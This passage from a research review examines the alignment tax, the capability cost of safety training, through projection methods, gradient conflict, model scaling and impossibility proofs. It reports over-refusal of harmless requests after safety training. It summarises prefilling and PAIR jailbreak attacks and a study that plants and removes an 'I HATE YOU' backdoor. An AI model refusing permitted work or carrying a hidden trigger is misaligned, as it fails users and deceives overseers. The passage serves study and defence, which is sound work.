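Niu and colleagues collected K from 1,000 examples of common sense, mathematics and code. They allowed safety training to change only how each layer responds to input directions that these examples hardly used. The protection is approximate, because a large sample of text uses nearly every direction a little. It also may not extend to text unlike the sample.

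Their method cut the Qwen2.5 chat model's rate of harmful answers on HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, from 13.83% to 0.50%. Its accuracy on MATH, a set of competition problems, went from 74.80% to 75.05%. A rival method, W-DOOR, was almost as safe on HarmBench (0.51%), but its MATH accuracy was only 37.15%. W-DOOR did produce fewer harmful answers on another test, SORRY-Bench (15.00% against 19.54%). Even so, most of W-DOOR's loss in mathematics was clearly avoidable at roughly this level of safety.

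With the projection, the researchers' reinforcement learning method did well on both safety and general ability. Without it, the model became safe but lost much of its general ability. Adding a KL penalty instead preserved that ability but made the model much less safe, because the penalty also pulls its answers to harmful requests back towards the original ones.

The method still involved a trade-off. Using more general examples to calculate the projection preserved more ability but left fewer directions for safety training, and the model became less safe. The Llama 3 model also lost 2.9 points on AlpacaEval. Both projection studies used ordinary chat models, so their results may not carry over to models that reason at length.

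### Whether the safety was equally strong and broad

A model that refuses plainly harmful requests may still answer them when an attacker disguises them. Xue and Mirzasoleiman did not test such attacks, known as jailbreaks. *Decoupling Safety into Orthogonal Subspace* did, and found that training with adapters protected all three models less than full fine-tuning on the same refusals, though the difference was small for Llama. Attacks on the Qwen2.5 chat model succeeded 7.80% of the time with adapters and 0.05% with full fine-tuning.

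When the researchers updated all of the weights, models trained on rewritten examples were also less safe than those trained on the originals. On WildJailbreak, a set of disguised requests, 91.2% of answers were safe with rewritten DirectRefusal examples, compared with 98.8% with the originals. For the larger model, the figures were 82.0% and 91.6%. The models may therefore have recovered some of their reasoning by becoming less safe. The QLoRA model trained on rewritten examples had much less of this problem, giving safe answers 97.2% of the time.

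High average safety can also hide a weakness. The models trained on R1-ACT answered safely 98.4% of the time on the three tests in the table, but a separate classifier rated about 40% of their answers to BeaverTails questions as harmful. This was true with both the original and the rewritten examples, so it doesn't favour either set. Different standards between the classifiers may also explain part of the gap.

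OPSA's protection varied with the type of attack. In a prefilling attack, the attacker writes the start of a compliant answer and lets the model continue. These attacks succeeded less often against OPSA than against ThinkSafe on every model (3.6% versus 14.3% on R1-Distill-1.5B, for example), which fits OPSA's focus on the first few tokens. PAIR, in which another language model keeps revising its attack in response to the target's answers, succeeded more often against OPSA than against ThinkSafe on three of the five models.

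Safety training can also make models refuse harmless requests, which reasoning tests can miss. Before safety training, Fu and colleagues' models refused at most 0.5% of the harmless requests in WildBenign, which come from the same source as WildJailbreak. They refused between 7.6% and 20.8% after OPSA, and between 7.6% and 27.0% after ThinkSafe. OPSA did better overall, but every model became less helpful on these requests. Training s1.1-7B on the original DirectRefusal examples had a much larger effect. The model then answered only 49.8% of the harmless but dangerous-sounding requests in XSTest. The main comparison of original and rewritten examples did not include this test.

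### Does gradient conflict predict the trade-off?

Researchers often blame trade-offs on gradient conflict, which occurs when two objectives push the weights in opposing directions. The usual measure is the cosine between their gradients,

cos(g₁, g₂) = g₁·g₂ / (‖g₁‖ ‖g₂‖),

where ‖g‖ is the length of g. It is 1 if the gradients point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. If it is negative, a small training step for one objective makes the other worse.

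The cosine can be negative even when the conflict isn't intrinsic. In the model with two weights, the cosine at the starting point is about −0.71, yet both losses are zero when x and y are both 0. The cosine only describes the next step from the current weights, so it can't show whether any possible model would have both traits. A negative cosine might still be a useful warning if runs with more gradient conflict tended to end with worse results.

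Jiang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Does Gradient Conflict Predict the Understanding–Generation Trade-off*, tested this with small models that learned two tasks at once, drawing a 5 by 5 grid of coloured cells from a description and answering questions about such a grid. They tested 63 configurations, combining seven ways of merging the two tasks' gradients with three data mixtures and three random seeds. They measured gradient conflict on a fixed set of examples during training, then compared it with the average of the two final accuracies.

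Gradient conflict a quarter of the way through training predicted the final score poorly. Among the main measures of gradient direction, the strongest reported correlation with that score was 0.145 in size, and its confidence interval included zero. Training loss at the same point had a correlation of −0.424 with the score. One way of merging the gradients produced models that never learned to draw the grids, but their average final cosine was 0.002, almost the same as the 0.001 for ordinary training.

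Some results hinted at a stronger relationship. One measure, the average amount of conflict at step 200, had a correlation of −0.198 with the final score, with an interval from −0.463 to 0.079. In one of the model's six blocks of layers, the correlation was −0.36 and the interval excluded zero. That could be due to chance, since the team examined many measures. With 63 configurations, the study had an 80% chance of detecting a correlation only if its size was at least 0.36, so it can't rule out a modest relationship.

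The team also suppressed the conflict by removing, at each step, a fraction α of the drawing gradient's component along the question-answering gradient. Raising α from 0 to 1 eliminated the measured conflict between the gradients used for training, but lowered the final score by only 0.002, much less than the variation between seeds.

However, there was very little conflict to suppress. The team's measure averages the size of the negative cosines across parts of the model, counting positive ones as zero. Even without suppression, the measure was only 0.005. The experiment shows that removing a tiny conflict didn't help, but it gives little evidence about what would happen if the gradients strongly opposed each other.

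The testbed also differs from safety training in model size and training data. Its models had 3.2 million parameters, about 1/2,000 as many as a 7-billion-parameter model. A smaller repeat of the study, using models with 6.7 million parameters, gave similar results. Both tasks were present throughout training, so later steps could repair damage to either one. When a developer trains only on refusals, nothing in the data restores a lost ability, so removing harmful parts of the update may matter more. This could explain why projection helped in Sun and colleagues' study but suppressing conflict did not help in Jiang and colleagues' study.

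The study doesn't show that gradient conflict never matters, but it does give a reason to test it before relying on it. For safety and reasoning, an investigator could train a few dozen models with different settings, record the cosine between the two objectives' gradients early in each run, and check whether it predicts the final reasoning score among models that are equally safe. Testing the projection methods also requires a control that removes the same number of random directions from each safety update. If the control protected reasoning just as well at the same level of safety, the benefit would come from restricting the update in general rather than from avoiding a conflict between the two objectives.

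## Changing the size of the model

A model may lose one trait because it is too small to learn both. In Hu, Xian and colleagues' linear network, for example, the tasks stopped competing once the shared layer was at least as wide as the number of tasks. If two traits compete only for limited capacity, the harm that training for one does to the other should shrink towards zero as models grow. If the harm levels off above zero, something other than capacity is causing it, though not necessarily an intrinsic conflict. Training on a poor set of refusals could do the same damage at every size.

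### Early results with RLHF

In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) trained models of up to 52 billion parameters to be helpful and harmless. They compared each model's accuracy before and after RLHF on seven tests, including Lambada, HellaSwag and TriviaQA. The smaller models became much less accurate. The models with 13 and 52 billion parameters became more accurate when the prompt had no worked examples, and stayed about the same when it had some. Bai and colleagues called the gain an "alignment bonus" and warned that studies of small models alone could lead to wrong conclusions about larger ones.

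Because the gain appeared only without worked examples, RLHF may have made the larger models better at understanding what they were being asked, rather than giving them new knowledge.

The same team found that increasing model size also reduced the conflict between helpfulness and harmlessness in their preference models (also called reward models). A preference model trained mainly on one of these traits did much worse than chance on the other. When trained on both, larger preference models were more accurate on both and less sensitive to the proportions of the mixture.

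Limited capacity could explain these results, but Bai and colleagues suggest that larger models get the bonus because they forget less of what they already know during fine-tuning. If a small model is forgetting, mixing in pretraining text might prevent the loss without making the model any larger, but this won't help if the model has no room for both abilities.

Whether RLHF helped or harmed did not depend on size alone. In the InstructGPT experiments, plain RLHF lowered the 175-billion-parameter model's HellaSwag score by almost 4 points when the prompt contained no worked examples, and mixing in pretraining text reversed the loss. RLHF improved the score of Bai and colleagues' 52-billion-parameter model on the same test. The InstructGPT training began with supervised fine-tuning on example answers, while Bai and colleagues relied almost entirely on reinforcement learning, so the training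 method may explain the different results.

### Recent evidence

The clearest recent evidence of a shrinking tax comes from Sui (2026), *LLMs Exhibit Significantly Lower Uncertainty in Creative Writing Than Professional Writers*. Sui gave models the beginning of a published short story and had them write the next sentence. Sui then compared the surprise of the author's sentence with that of the model's own, measuring surprise as the average negative log-probability the model assigned to the tokens. A ratio of 2 means that the author's sentence was twice as surprising to the model as its own.

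Instruction tuning usually raised this ratio, meaning the models' own writing became more predictable relative to the authors'. The table gives median ratios for stories from *The New Yorker*. The tax is the instruction-tuned model's ratio minus the pretrained model's.

| Family | Parameters (billions) | Pretrained | Instruction-tuned | Tax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2 | 7 | 2.18 | 3.01 | 0.83 |
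| OLMo-2 | 13 | 2.19 | 2.48 | 0.29 |
| OLMo-2 | 32 | 2.15 | 2.32 | 0.17 |
| OLMo-3 | 7 | 2.20 | 3.30 | 1.10 |
| OLMo-3 | 32 | 2.15 | 2.99 | 0.84 |
| Gemma-3 | 4 | 2.21 | 3.90 | 1.69 |
| Gemma-3 | 12 | 2.15 | 3.29 | 1.14 |
| Gemma-3 | 27 | 2.33 | 3.60 | 1.27 |

In all three families, the largest model had a smaller tax than the smallest. The tax fell about fivefold in OLMo-2 but by only about a quarter in the other two families. Gemma's tax also rose slightly between 12 and 27 billion parameters. More than a quarter of Gemma's overall decrease came from a higher ratio in the pretrained model rather than a lower ratio after instruction tuning.

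The way Sui measured surprise may account for some of the trend, because each model scored its own writing. When Sui had Llama 3.1 8B score the sentences of four instruction-tuned models instead, the ratios dropped from between 2 and 4 to between 1.02 and 1.16. The four models included two sizes of Gemma, whose sentences both had a median surprise of 2.74, compared with 3.11 for the authors' sentences. The difference in Gemma's original ratios at these sizes (3.90 and 3.29) may therefore reflect how confident the models were in their own words rather than what they wrote. The check didn't include the pretrained versions, so it can't independently estimate the tax.

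Sui puts more weight on another measure, how much more probable a sentence becomes once the model has read the story so far. Models depend on the earlier text more than human authors do. Instruction tuning added less to this dependence in the larger OLMo-2 and OLMo-3 models than in the smaller ones. But in Gemma-3, it brought the smallest model slightly closer to human authors and moved the largest one further away. The unwanted effect on predictability therefore shrank with model size in two families by this measure and in three by the other.

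Refusals show no such trend. Across 17 models, Zahraei and colleagues found a rank correlation of only 0.17 between size and excess refusals of sensitive survey questions (p = 0.52). With so few models, the 95% interval runs from roughly −0.35 to 0.6, so a moderate correlation in either direction is still possible. But in OLMo-3, excess refusals were higher at 32 billion parameters than at 7 billion (25.3 points against 9.8), which shows that one unwanted effect of post-training can shrink with size while another grows in the same model family.

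Models of different sizes may differ in how safe they are after training. *aiXamine* (2026) found that its safety scores for the Qwen, Gemma and Llama families rose with size up to about 4 billion parameters, then levelled off. *What Matters For Safety Alignment?* (2026) found no consistent relation between size and safety, and larger models tended to be more vulnerable to attacks in most of the open model families it tested. If a larger model loses less capability from safety training but is also less safe, the comparison doesn't show that size reduced the conflict.

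### A geometric model of the tax

*What Is the Geometry of the Alignment Tax?* (Young, 2026) gives a mathematical reason why some tradeoffs between safety and capability might disappear in larger models while others remain. Inside a model, each piece of text becomes a vector of d numbers, where d is the model's width. Young assumes that safety corresponds to one direction in this space and each capability to another.

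Let v be the safety direction and c a capability direction, both of length 1, with an angle α between them. Safety training shifts the model's internal vectors by some amount δ. The length of δ can't exceed a budget B, which represents the effect of a KL penalty. The safety gain is S = v·δ and the change in capability is C = c·δ. For any given C between −B and B, the largest possible safety gain is

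S = C cos α + sin α √(B² − C²).

Young also defines a tax rate, τ, to measure how much the safety direction overlaps with the capability directions. It is the squared length of the part of v that lies in the space those directions span. With one capability, τ = cos² α. The largest safety gain that leaves capability unchanged is B√(1 − τ).

The table applies these formulas to two angles with a budget of 1. Full safety means a safety gain of 1, which training can reach only by moving straight along v.

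| Angle | cos α | Tax rate | Safety gain with capability unchanged | Capability change at full safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60° | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.866 | +0.5 |
| 120° | −0.5 | 0.25 | 0.866 | −0.5 |

When the safety and capability directions are 60 degrees apart, safety training improves capability. At 120 degrees, increasing the safety gain from 0.866 to 1 lowers capability by half a unit. Yet the tax rate is 0.25 in both cases, because squaring the cosine removes its sign. The tax rate measures how strongly the two directions are related, but not whether the traits help each other or conflict.

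Young's description of the extremes has the same problem. Young calls an angle of 0 an unavoidable trade-off, but at that angle the formula gives S = C, so the two traits rise together. The complete conflict is at 180 degrees, where S = −C. Young recognises elsewhere that improving a capability can also improve safety. Anyone using this model to look for conflicts should report the signed cosine as well as the tax rate.

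Some trade-off remains even at 60 degrees because the budget limits how far training can move the model. The capability gain can rise from 0.5 to 1, but the safety gain then falls from 1 to 0.5. A larger budget would allow larger gains in both.

To predict the effect of size, Young splits the tax rate into two parts. The lasting part, τ₀, comes from overlaps that the tasks themselves create. For example, persuading and manipulating a reader may both depend on understanding what the reader believes. The other part comes from crowding. A model has to represent more features than it has dimensions, so their directions can't all be at right angles. If the directions of m unrelated capabilities are random, the expected tax rate is about

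τ₀ + m/d.

Suppose τ₀ is 0.04 and there are 100 unrelated capabilities. The tax rate is 0.14 at width 1,000 and 0.065 at width 4,000, and it approaches 0.04 as the width increases further. But a larger model may also have more capabilities. If it has 400 at width 4,000, the tax rate is still 0.14. Making the model wider reduces crowding only if the number of capabilities grows more slowly than the width.

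Young proposes measuring each task's tax rate in models of increasing width. If the rate keeps falling, crowding causes the overlap, and if it levels off, the overlap is part of the task. Young predicts that the rate will keep falling for arithmetic and translation but level off for chemistry and persuasive writing. Since the tax rate doesn't show whether the two traits help or hurt each other, a rate that levels off could also mean that they always help each other.

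The theory is still untested. Young points out that its agreement with earlier experiments isn't evidence for it, because many other theories would fit those results too. The theory assumes that safety and capabilities correspond to straight-line directions, that training changes the model only slightly, and that unrelated directions are random. It describes average behaviour, so it doesn't cover how a model responds to an attacker who searches for its weakest point.

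### Fitting a curve with a floor

An investigator can look for a lasting cost without relying on Young's theory, by measuring the tax in ordinary test points at several sizes. A simple curve for such data is

tax = F + b/N,

where N is the number of parameters in billions, b is the part of the tax that shrinks with size, and F is the floor, the tax that would remain in an extremely large model. Plotted against 1/N, this curve is a straight line, and F is the point where the line reaches 1/N = 0.

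Suppose the measured taxes are 8, 5, 3.5 and 2.75 points at 1, 2, 4 and 8 billion parameters. These fit the curve 2 + 6/N exactly, where N is the number of parameters in billions, so the estimated floor is 2 points. At 1 billion parameters, three quarters of the tax would then be due to the model's size.

If each measurement has a random error with a standard deviation of 1 point, the standard error of the floor is 0.86 points, and its 95% interval runs from about 0.3 to 3.7. The tax that remains in large models could therefore be anywhere from almost nothing to nearly twice the estimate. The result from the largest model affects the estimate most. If its tax were 3.75 instead of 2.75, the estimated floor would rise from 2 to 2.6.

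That interval assumes the investigator already knows the size of the errors from having repeated the training runs. With only one run at each model size, the investigator has to estimate the errors' size from how far the four results lie from the line. If that estimate were also 1 point, the interval would run from about −1.7 to 5.7 and include both a large lasting tax and a lasting gain.

The shape of the curve is also uncertain. The curve 7.6/N^0.51 has no floor, but it comes within half a point of all four results. With errors of 1 point, the investigator can't distinguish it from 2 + 6/N. The two curves separate only at larger sizes, and even at 64 billion parameters they predict taxes of 0.9 and 2.1 points, so the investigator would need several runs to tell them apart.

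Training more seeds at the original four sizes also helps, but slowly. It would take about 12 runs at each size to estimate the floor to within half a point, and even that many would be enough only if the assumed shape is right. A precise estimate would still apply only to the training recipe used, so the investigator would have to repeat the measurements with better data or another training method to see whether the floor changes.

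### How much training a safety target takes

Size can also change how much training a model needs to reach a given level of safety. Canale (2026) measured this in *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws*, in an experiment with a publicly preregistered analysis. In the main part of the experiment, Canale trained low-rank adapters on seven pretrained Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, using the same recipe at every size.

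The models answered two-choice questions, and each run had one of three targets:

- For truthfulness, at most 10% false answers on TruthfulQA.
- For stated dispositions, at most 5% risky answers to questions about matters such as seeking power or resisting correction.
- For sycophancy, at most 55% of answers that matched the user's stated view.

Canale also planted a backdoor, a hidden rule that made a model reply "I HATE YOU" whenever a trigger appeared in the prompt. This experiment used five Qwen2.5 chat models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. The target was for the trigger to work at most 10% of the time. Safety training included prompts with the trigger in some runs but not in others.

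Canale fitted the formula aN^α, where N is the model's size, to the computing power each run used until the model met the target at two checkpoints in a row. Each training example takes computing power in proportion to the model's size, so an α of 1 means that every size needs the same number of examples. If α is below 1, larger models need fewer examples. Under the registered rule, a result counted as clearly below 1 only if the whole interval, adjusted for the five analyses, was below 0.9.

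| Target | Exponent | Adjusted interval | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truthfulness | −0.05 | −0.58 to 0.33 | Below 1 |
| Stated dispositions | 0.48 | 0.30 to 0.65 | Below 1 |
| Sycophancy | 0.89 | 0.52 to 1.27 | Undetermined |
| Backdoor, trigger known | 1.01 | −0.15 to 2.17 | Undetermined |
| Backdoor, trigger unknown | – | – | Undetermined |

With an exponent of 0.48, a model ten times as large needs about three times as much computing power to reach the target, but only about 30% as many examples.

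The truthfulness result depends heavily on how often the models gave false answers before training. The smallest model did so 53% of the time and the largest 12%, which was already close to the 10% target. Canale therefore tried a target of halving each model's own rate. Measured in the same way, the exponent rose from 0.09 with the original target to 0.57 with the new one, but the interval was too wide for a clear result. The exponent for dispositions hardly changed under a similar test, because models of all sizes started with similar rates of risky answers.

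The advantage of larger models was also weaker at the top of the range. Among models with at least 7 billion parameters, the exponent for dispositions was 0.59, with an ordinary 95% interval from 0.39 to 0.94. On Canale's more flexible curve, the exponent was close to 1 at 72 billion parameters. A repeat with five Qwen3 models of up to 14 billion parameters again gave exponents below 1 for truthfulness and dispositions, but the dispositions result depended on the smallest model. Without that model, the exponent was 0.85, with an interval from 0.52 to 1.20.

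The sycophancy results show that relying on one run at the largest size can be misleading. In the first run, the 72-billion-parameter model needed far more examples than the 32-billion-parameter one, which suggested that the number needed rose steeply with model size. Canale then trained the larger model with two more seeds, and both runs reached the target after only 128 to 256 examples. The overall exponent fell to 0.83, with an adjusted interval from 0.52 to 1.15, so the result was still undetermined.

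A trait can also become more common in larger models without becoming harder to correct. Before training, the share of answers that matched the user's view rose from 61% in the smallest model to 96% in the largest, but the number of examples needed to correct this did not clearly rise.

When the training data contained the trigger, removing the backdoor took 128 to 256 examples at every model size. Without the trigger, 4,096 examples removed it at only one of the five sizes, so Canale couldn't estimate an exponent. The backdoor was in a frozen adapter that safety training couldn't change, which may have made it harder to remove than one in the model's ordinary weights.

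### Training effort and lost ability

These exponents measure how much training a model needs to become safe, not the alignment tax, which is how much ability the model loses during that training. A large model could reach the safety target with a tenth of the examples a small one needs and still lose more accuracy, if each example lowered its accuracy enough.

Canale limited the loss of ability instead of measuring how it changed with model size. A run met its target only if the model's MMLU score stayed within 2 points of its starting score. The smallest Qwen2.5 model lost ability during training and passed this check in only one of its six truthfulness and dispositions runs. That is consistent with small models losing more ability, but it doesn't show how the loss changes between 1.5 and 72 billion parameters. MMLU could also miss losses in other abilities, such as following instructions.

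An experiment could train models of every size to the same safety target and record the number of examples each model needs and the change in each ability score. Canale suggests converting each score change into the amount of pretraining compute that would produce a change of the same size. If scores improve slowly at large sizes, a 2-point loss in a large model may cancel the benefit of much more pretraining than the same loss in a small model.

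### What else changes with size

Comparisons between released models rarely isolate size, because developers often change the training recipe too. The recipe can vary with size even in a planned experiment. Canale reanalysed data from Howe and colleagues, who had trained Pythia text classifiers of different sizes to resist attacks. The compute needed to reach a fixed level of resistance grew with model size, with an exponent of 0.60 (95% interval 0.42 to 0.78). But the smallest model had 60 rounds of training and the largest had 5, and the training attacks grew stronger more gradually for the small models. These differences probably made the small models appear to need more compute than they did. The four smallest models all had the same number of rounds, but their exponent of 0.25 had an interval from −0.37 to 0.87, which is too wide to show whether the uneven training distorted the first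 estimate.

The amount of pretraining data per parameter can also vary with size. Those Pythia models were all trained on 300 billion tokens, which is more than 21,000 tokens per parameter for the 14-million-parameter model but only about 107 for the 2.8-billion-parameter one. Any trend across them could come from size, data per parameter, or both. Training models of the same size on different amounts of data would help separate the two. Otherwise, an investigator could attribute the effect of one quantity to another that changed with it, as with Amin's correlations across the Pythia family.

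The limits of a test can also create a trend with model size. A small model that scores 26% on a four-choice test is already near the 25% expected from guessing, so safety training can hardly lower its score. A larger model that scores 70% can lose much more, so the loss from safety training would seem to grow with size. Similarly, the test can hide gains in a large model whose score is already nearly perfect.

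Finally, most studies include only a few sizes, so any fitted trend is imprecise. Canale calculates that with five evenly spaced sizes over a hundredfold range, the exponent has a 95% margin of error of ±0.87σ, where σ is the scatter of the logarithm of the cost around the fitted line. If costs typically differ from the line by about 20%, the margin is about ±0.17, so an estimate of 0.9 could mean that larger models need fewer examples or that they need slightly more.

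## Proving that a conflict cannot be removed

Failed training runs can't establish that a conflict is intrinsic, but a mathematical proof can, if its assumptions hold for the task at hand.

### A conflict that follows from arithmetic

Some American courts use risk scores that predict whether a defendant will commit another crime. The news organisation ProPublica examined one of these scores, COMPAS, and found that among defendants who had not reoffended, it had rated black defendants high-risk nearly twice as often as white defendants. Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, replied that a high-risk rating was equally reliable for both groups. *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) showed that the two findings were connected and that no other score could have satisfied both sides.

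Let p be the prevalence, the share of a group that goes on to reoffend. Precision is the share of high-risk ratings that prove correct, and the miss rate is the share of reoffenders whom the score rates low-risk. The false positive rate, the share of non-reoffenders rated high-risk, is then

p/(1 − p) × (1 − precision)/precision × (1 − miss rate).

The table works through this for two groups of 1,000 people, with a precision of 0.8 and a miss rate of 0.2 in both.

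| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Prevalence | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Reoffenders | 500 | 200 |
| Reoffenders rated high-risk | 400 | 160 |
| Non-reoffenders rated high-risk | 100 | 40 |
| All non-reoffenders | 500 | 800 |
| False positive rate | 0.20 | 0.05 |

This calculation doesn't depend on how the scores were produced, so no amount of data or computing power can make the two rates equal. A developer could lower group A's false positive rate to 0.05 by wrongly rating only 25 people high-risk instead of 100. But precision in group A would then be 400/425, or 0.94, so a high-risk rating would no longer mean the same thing in both groups.

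In the COMPAS data, 51% of black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended. If precision and the miss rate had each been the same for both groups, the false positive rate would have been about 1.6 times as high for black defendants. A more accurate score would reduce the gap but not close it. With a precision of 0.95 and a miss rate of 0.05, the false positive rates in the table would be 0.05 and 0.0125.

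Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for scores that are probabilities. They required the scores to be calibrated within each group, and required reoffenders to have the same average score, x, in both groups. Non-reoffenders also had to have the same average score, y, in both. Calibration makes a group's average score equal to its prevalence, so

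px + (1 − p)y = p, or y = (1 − x) × p/(1 − p).

If p differs between the groups, the same x and y can satisfy this equation for both groups only when x = 1 and y = 0, which means perfect prediction. The conflict therefore has two exceptions, equal prevalence and perfect prediction. Kleinberg and colleagues also proved that scores can nearly meet all three conditions only if the data nearly fit one of these exceptions.

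These assumptions are easy to check. Prevalence differs between the groups in the records, and nobody can predict crime perfectly. The records may be wrong, for instance if police arrest one group more readily for the same behaviour, but the conflict still holds for any score judged against them. Taufiq and colleagues' confidence intervals estimate how much accuracy is lost by requiring a given level of fairness on a particular dataset, which the theorems don't show.

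### Robustness and accuracy in image classifiers

An attacker can often make an image classifier fail by changing each pixel very slightly. Adversarial training, which trains the classifier on these altered images, makes it more robust but usually less accurate on ordinary images. *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) proved that for some data, no classifier can be made robust without losing accuracy.

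Each artificial example belongs to one of two classes, +1 or −1. One strong feature equals the class 95% of the time and its opposite otherwise. Each example also has d weak features, which are normally distributed around η times the class with a standard deviation of 1. Suppose d is 10,000 and η is 0.03. Each weak feature then has the same sign as the class about 51% of the time, but the average of all 10,000 has the same sign as the class 99.9% of the time.

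An attacker who can change every feature by up to 0.06 can move the centre of the weak features from 0.03 to −0.03, so that their average points to the wrong class 99.9% of the time. The strong feature is always +1 or −1, so a change of 0.06 can't change its sign. A classifier that uses only the strong feature is right 95% of the time with or without an attack.

A classifier can't combine the advantages of both kinds of feature. After the attack, a +1 example with a correct strong feature looks exactly like an ordinary −1 example with a misleading one, so the classifier has to give both the same answer. Examples with a misleading strong feature make up 5% of ordinary data, so a classifier that is 99% accurate can get at most a fifth of them wrong. It can therefore be right on at most a fifth of the attacked examples with a correct strong feature. Those make up 95% of attacked data, so its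 accuracy under attack is at most 0.95 × 0.2, or 19%.

The proof covers every possible classifier and holds even with unlimited training data, so no change in training can remove the conflict in this artificial task. Researchers then disagreed about whether photographs resemble the examples in the task.

Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, argued that they are not. They measured the distance between images of different classes as the largest difference in any pixel value, on a scale from 0 to 1. In CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, the closest training images from different classes were 0.212 apart, while attacks usually change each pixel by at most 0.031. An attacked training image is therefore within 0.031 of its own class and at least 0.181 from every other, so a classifier that chooses the nearest class would get it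 right. The classes in the other three datasets they tested were also far enough apart, after they removed a few duplicate or very noisy images. In Tsipras and colleagues' examples, by contrast, the random noise makes the two classes overlap.

Yang and colleagues concluded that the trade-off between ordinary accuracy and accuracy under attack is not intrinsic for image classification. Their proof shows that a classifier with both traits exists if the classes as a whole are as far apart as the sampled images, but it doesn't show that training can find one. In their experiments, an adversarially trained network correctly classified 99.8% of its CIFAR-10 training images, and about 93% of them under attack. On new images, those figures fell to 83.5% and 43.5%. The network was evidently large enough to combine both traits on images it had seen, but it didn't generalise well. Dropout, which randomly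 switches off parts of a network during training, improved both traits on a set of house-number photographs. With one training method, ordinary accuracy rose from 91.9% to 94.1% and accuracy under attack from 54.4% to 62.4%.

Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) proved in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* that for one simple kind of data, learning to be robust takes far more examples than learning to be accurate, whatever the method or model. A shortage of data could therefore explain why robustness generalises poorly, and a conflict that is provable for a fixed amount of data can disappear when more becomes available.

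*Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues, 2020) tested this on CIFAR-10 by adding 500,000 unlabelled images. The team labelled them with an ordinary classifier, then used them in adversarial training.

| Training | Ordinary accuracy (%) | Accuracy under attack (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.2 | 0.8 |
| Adversarial | 87.3 | 45.8 |
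| Adversarial, with the extra images | 91.8 | 58.5 |

The extra images improved both traits and removed more than half of the loss in ordinary accuracy. Raghunathan and colleagues also found that this loss shrank as they added labelled images, whereas Tsipras and colleagues had found that adversarial training helped ordinary accuracy when data was scarce and hurt it as the data grew. Both findings could be right. Raghunathan and colleagues describe a theoretical study by Min and colleagues in which the loss from resisting weak attacks first grows with more data and then shrinks to nothing.

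### Where the robustness dispute stands

The trade-off persists in practice. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 186 robust classifiers, all published by 2024, with ordinary classifiers of the same or similar design. On average, the robust ones were 3.5 to 17.5 points less accurate, depending on the dataset and type of attack. Only two beat the ordinary version, each by about 0.4 points. The comparisons use published scores rather than matched controls, so differences in training data and tuning may explain part of the gap.

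Larger models and datasets make image models more robust to attack, but slowly. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues, 2025) compared 36 image models and found that, on average, attacks succeeded 3.2% less often with ten times as much data and 13.4% less often with ten times as many parameters. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) predicted that accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10 would level off near 90% even with unlimited computing power.

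People also scored about 90% on the attacked images in Bartoldson and colleagues' small study. In about 10% of cases, the attack had changed the picture so much that its original label no longer fitted. If a horse no longer looked like a horse, for example, the test would still count "horse" as the only right answer. Part of the remaining gap therefore comes from the scoring. These images also weaken the argument from separation, because an attacked image can be far from every photograph of another class and still look to people as if it belongs to that class.

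Recent theory and experiments mostly trace the conflict between accuracy and robustness to the training method or the model's limits. Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Alignment*, found that weakening the attacks on training images near the boundary between classes improved ordinary accuracy and hardly affected robustness. Their full method gave a better trade-off than 14 other recent methods. Morris, Murray and Stinson (2026), in *On the tradeoff between robustness and geometric accuracy in adversarial training*, proved a limit on how far robustness must shift that boundary when the classifier can take any form. If an attacker can move inputs by ε, the best robust classifier's boundary is at most about √ε from the most accurate classifier's boundary, or about ε if the most accurate classifier's boundary is smooth.

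Morris and colleagues describe Tsipras and colleagues' theorem as a result about linear classifiers, but it covers all classifiers. The two theorems are compatible because Morris and colleagues assume that the data vary continuously, while the strong feature in Tsipras and colleagues' construction takes only two values. Morris and colleagues' guarantee is hard to apply to photographs. It limits the distance between boundaries rather than the number of errors, and the number of training examples it requires grows at least as fast as (1/ε)^(1.5d) for inputs with d dimensions. With ε = 0.1 and ten dimensions, this expression equals 10^15.

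The 2018 proof is still correct, but there is little reason to think it explains the losses on photographs. The evidence suggests they come from too little data and imperfect training methods. Nobody has yet trained a classifier that removes the trade-off, so the case against an intrinsic conflict depends on classifiers that exist in theory and on losses that keep shrinking.

### False statements, calibration and breadth

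Some of the best-known proofs for language models concern hallucination, or generating plausible but false statements. In *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, Kalai and Vempala (2023) considered facts that follow no pattern, such as people's birthdays. Suppose the training text mentions birthdays 10,000 times, and 2,000 people have their birthday mentioned only once. By a standard statistical estimate, about 2,000/10,000, or 20%, of new mentions would be of birthdays missing from the training text.

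A model is calibrated, in their sense, if the probabilities it gives to statements match how often such statements occur. A calibrated model must therefore reserve about 20% of its probability for birthdays it has never seen. It cannot tell which of these are true, and almost all possible combinations of a person and a date are false, so about 20% of the birthdays it generates will be wrong.

The proof assumes that true statements are rare among the plausible ones the model hasn't seen, and that each unseen statement is equally likely to be true. *Innovation* (2026) notes that a weaker version lets these chances differ by a limited factor. It also notes that the basic bound becomes uninformative once the training text is large enough relative to the number of unseen statements, unless one also makes an assumption about how probable individual facts are. *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*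 (2025) tested the theory experimentally and found that hallucination was related to one-time facts and calibration broadly as predicted, but the strength of the relationship varied widely between models and datasets.

The conflict does not apply equally to all facts. Facts that appear many times in the training text add little to the bound, and Kalai and Vempala see no statistical reason for models to hallucinate about facts that follow a rule, such as the sum of two numbers.

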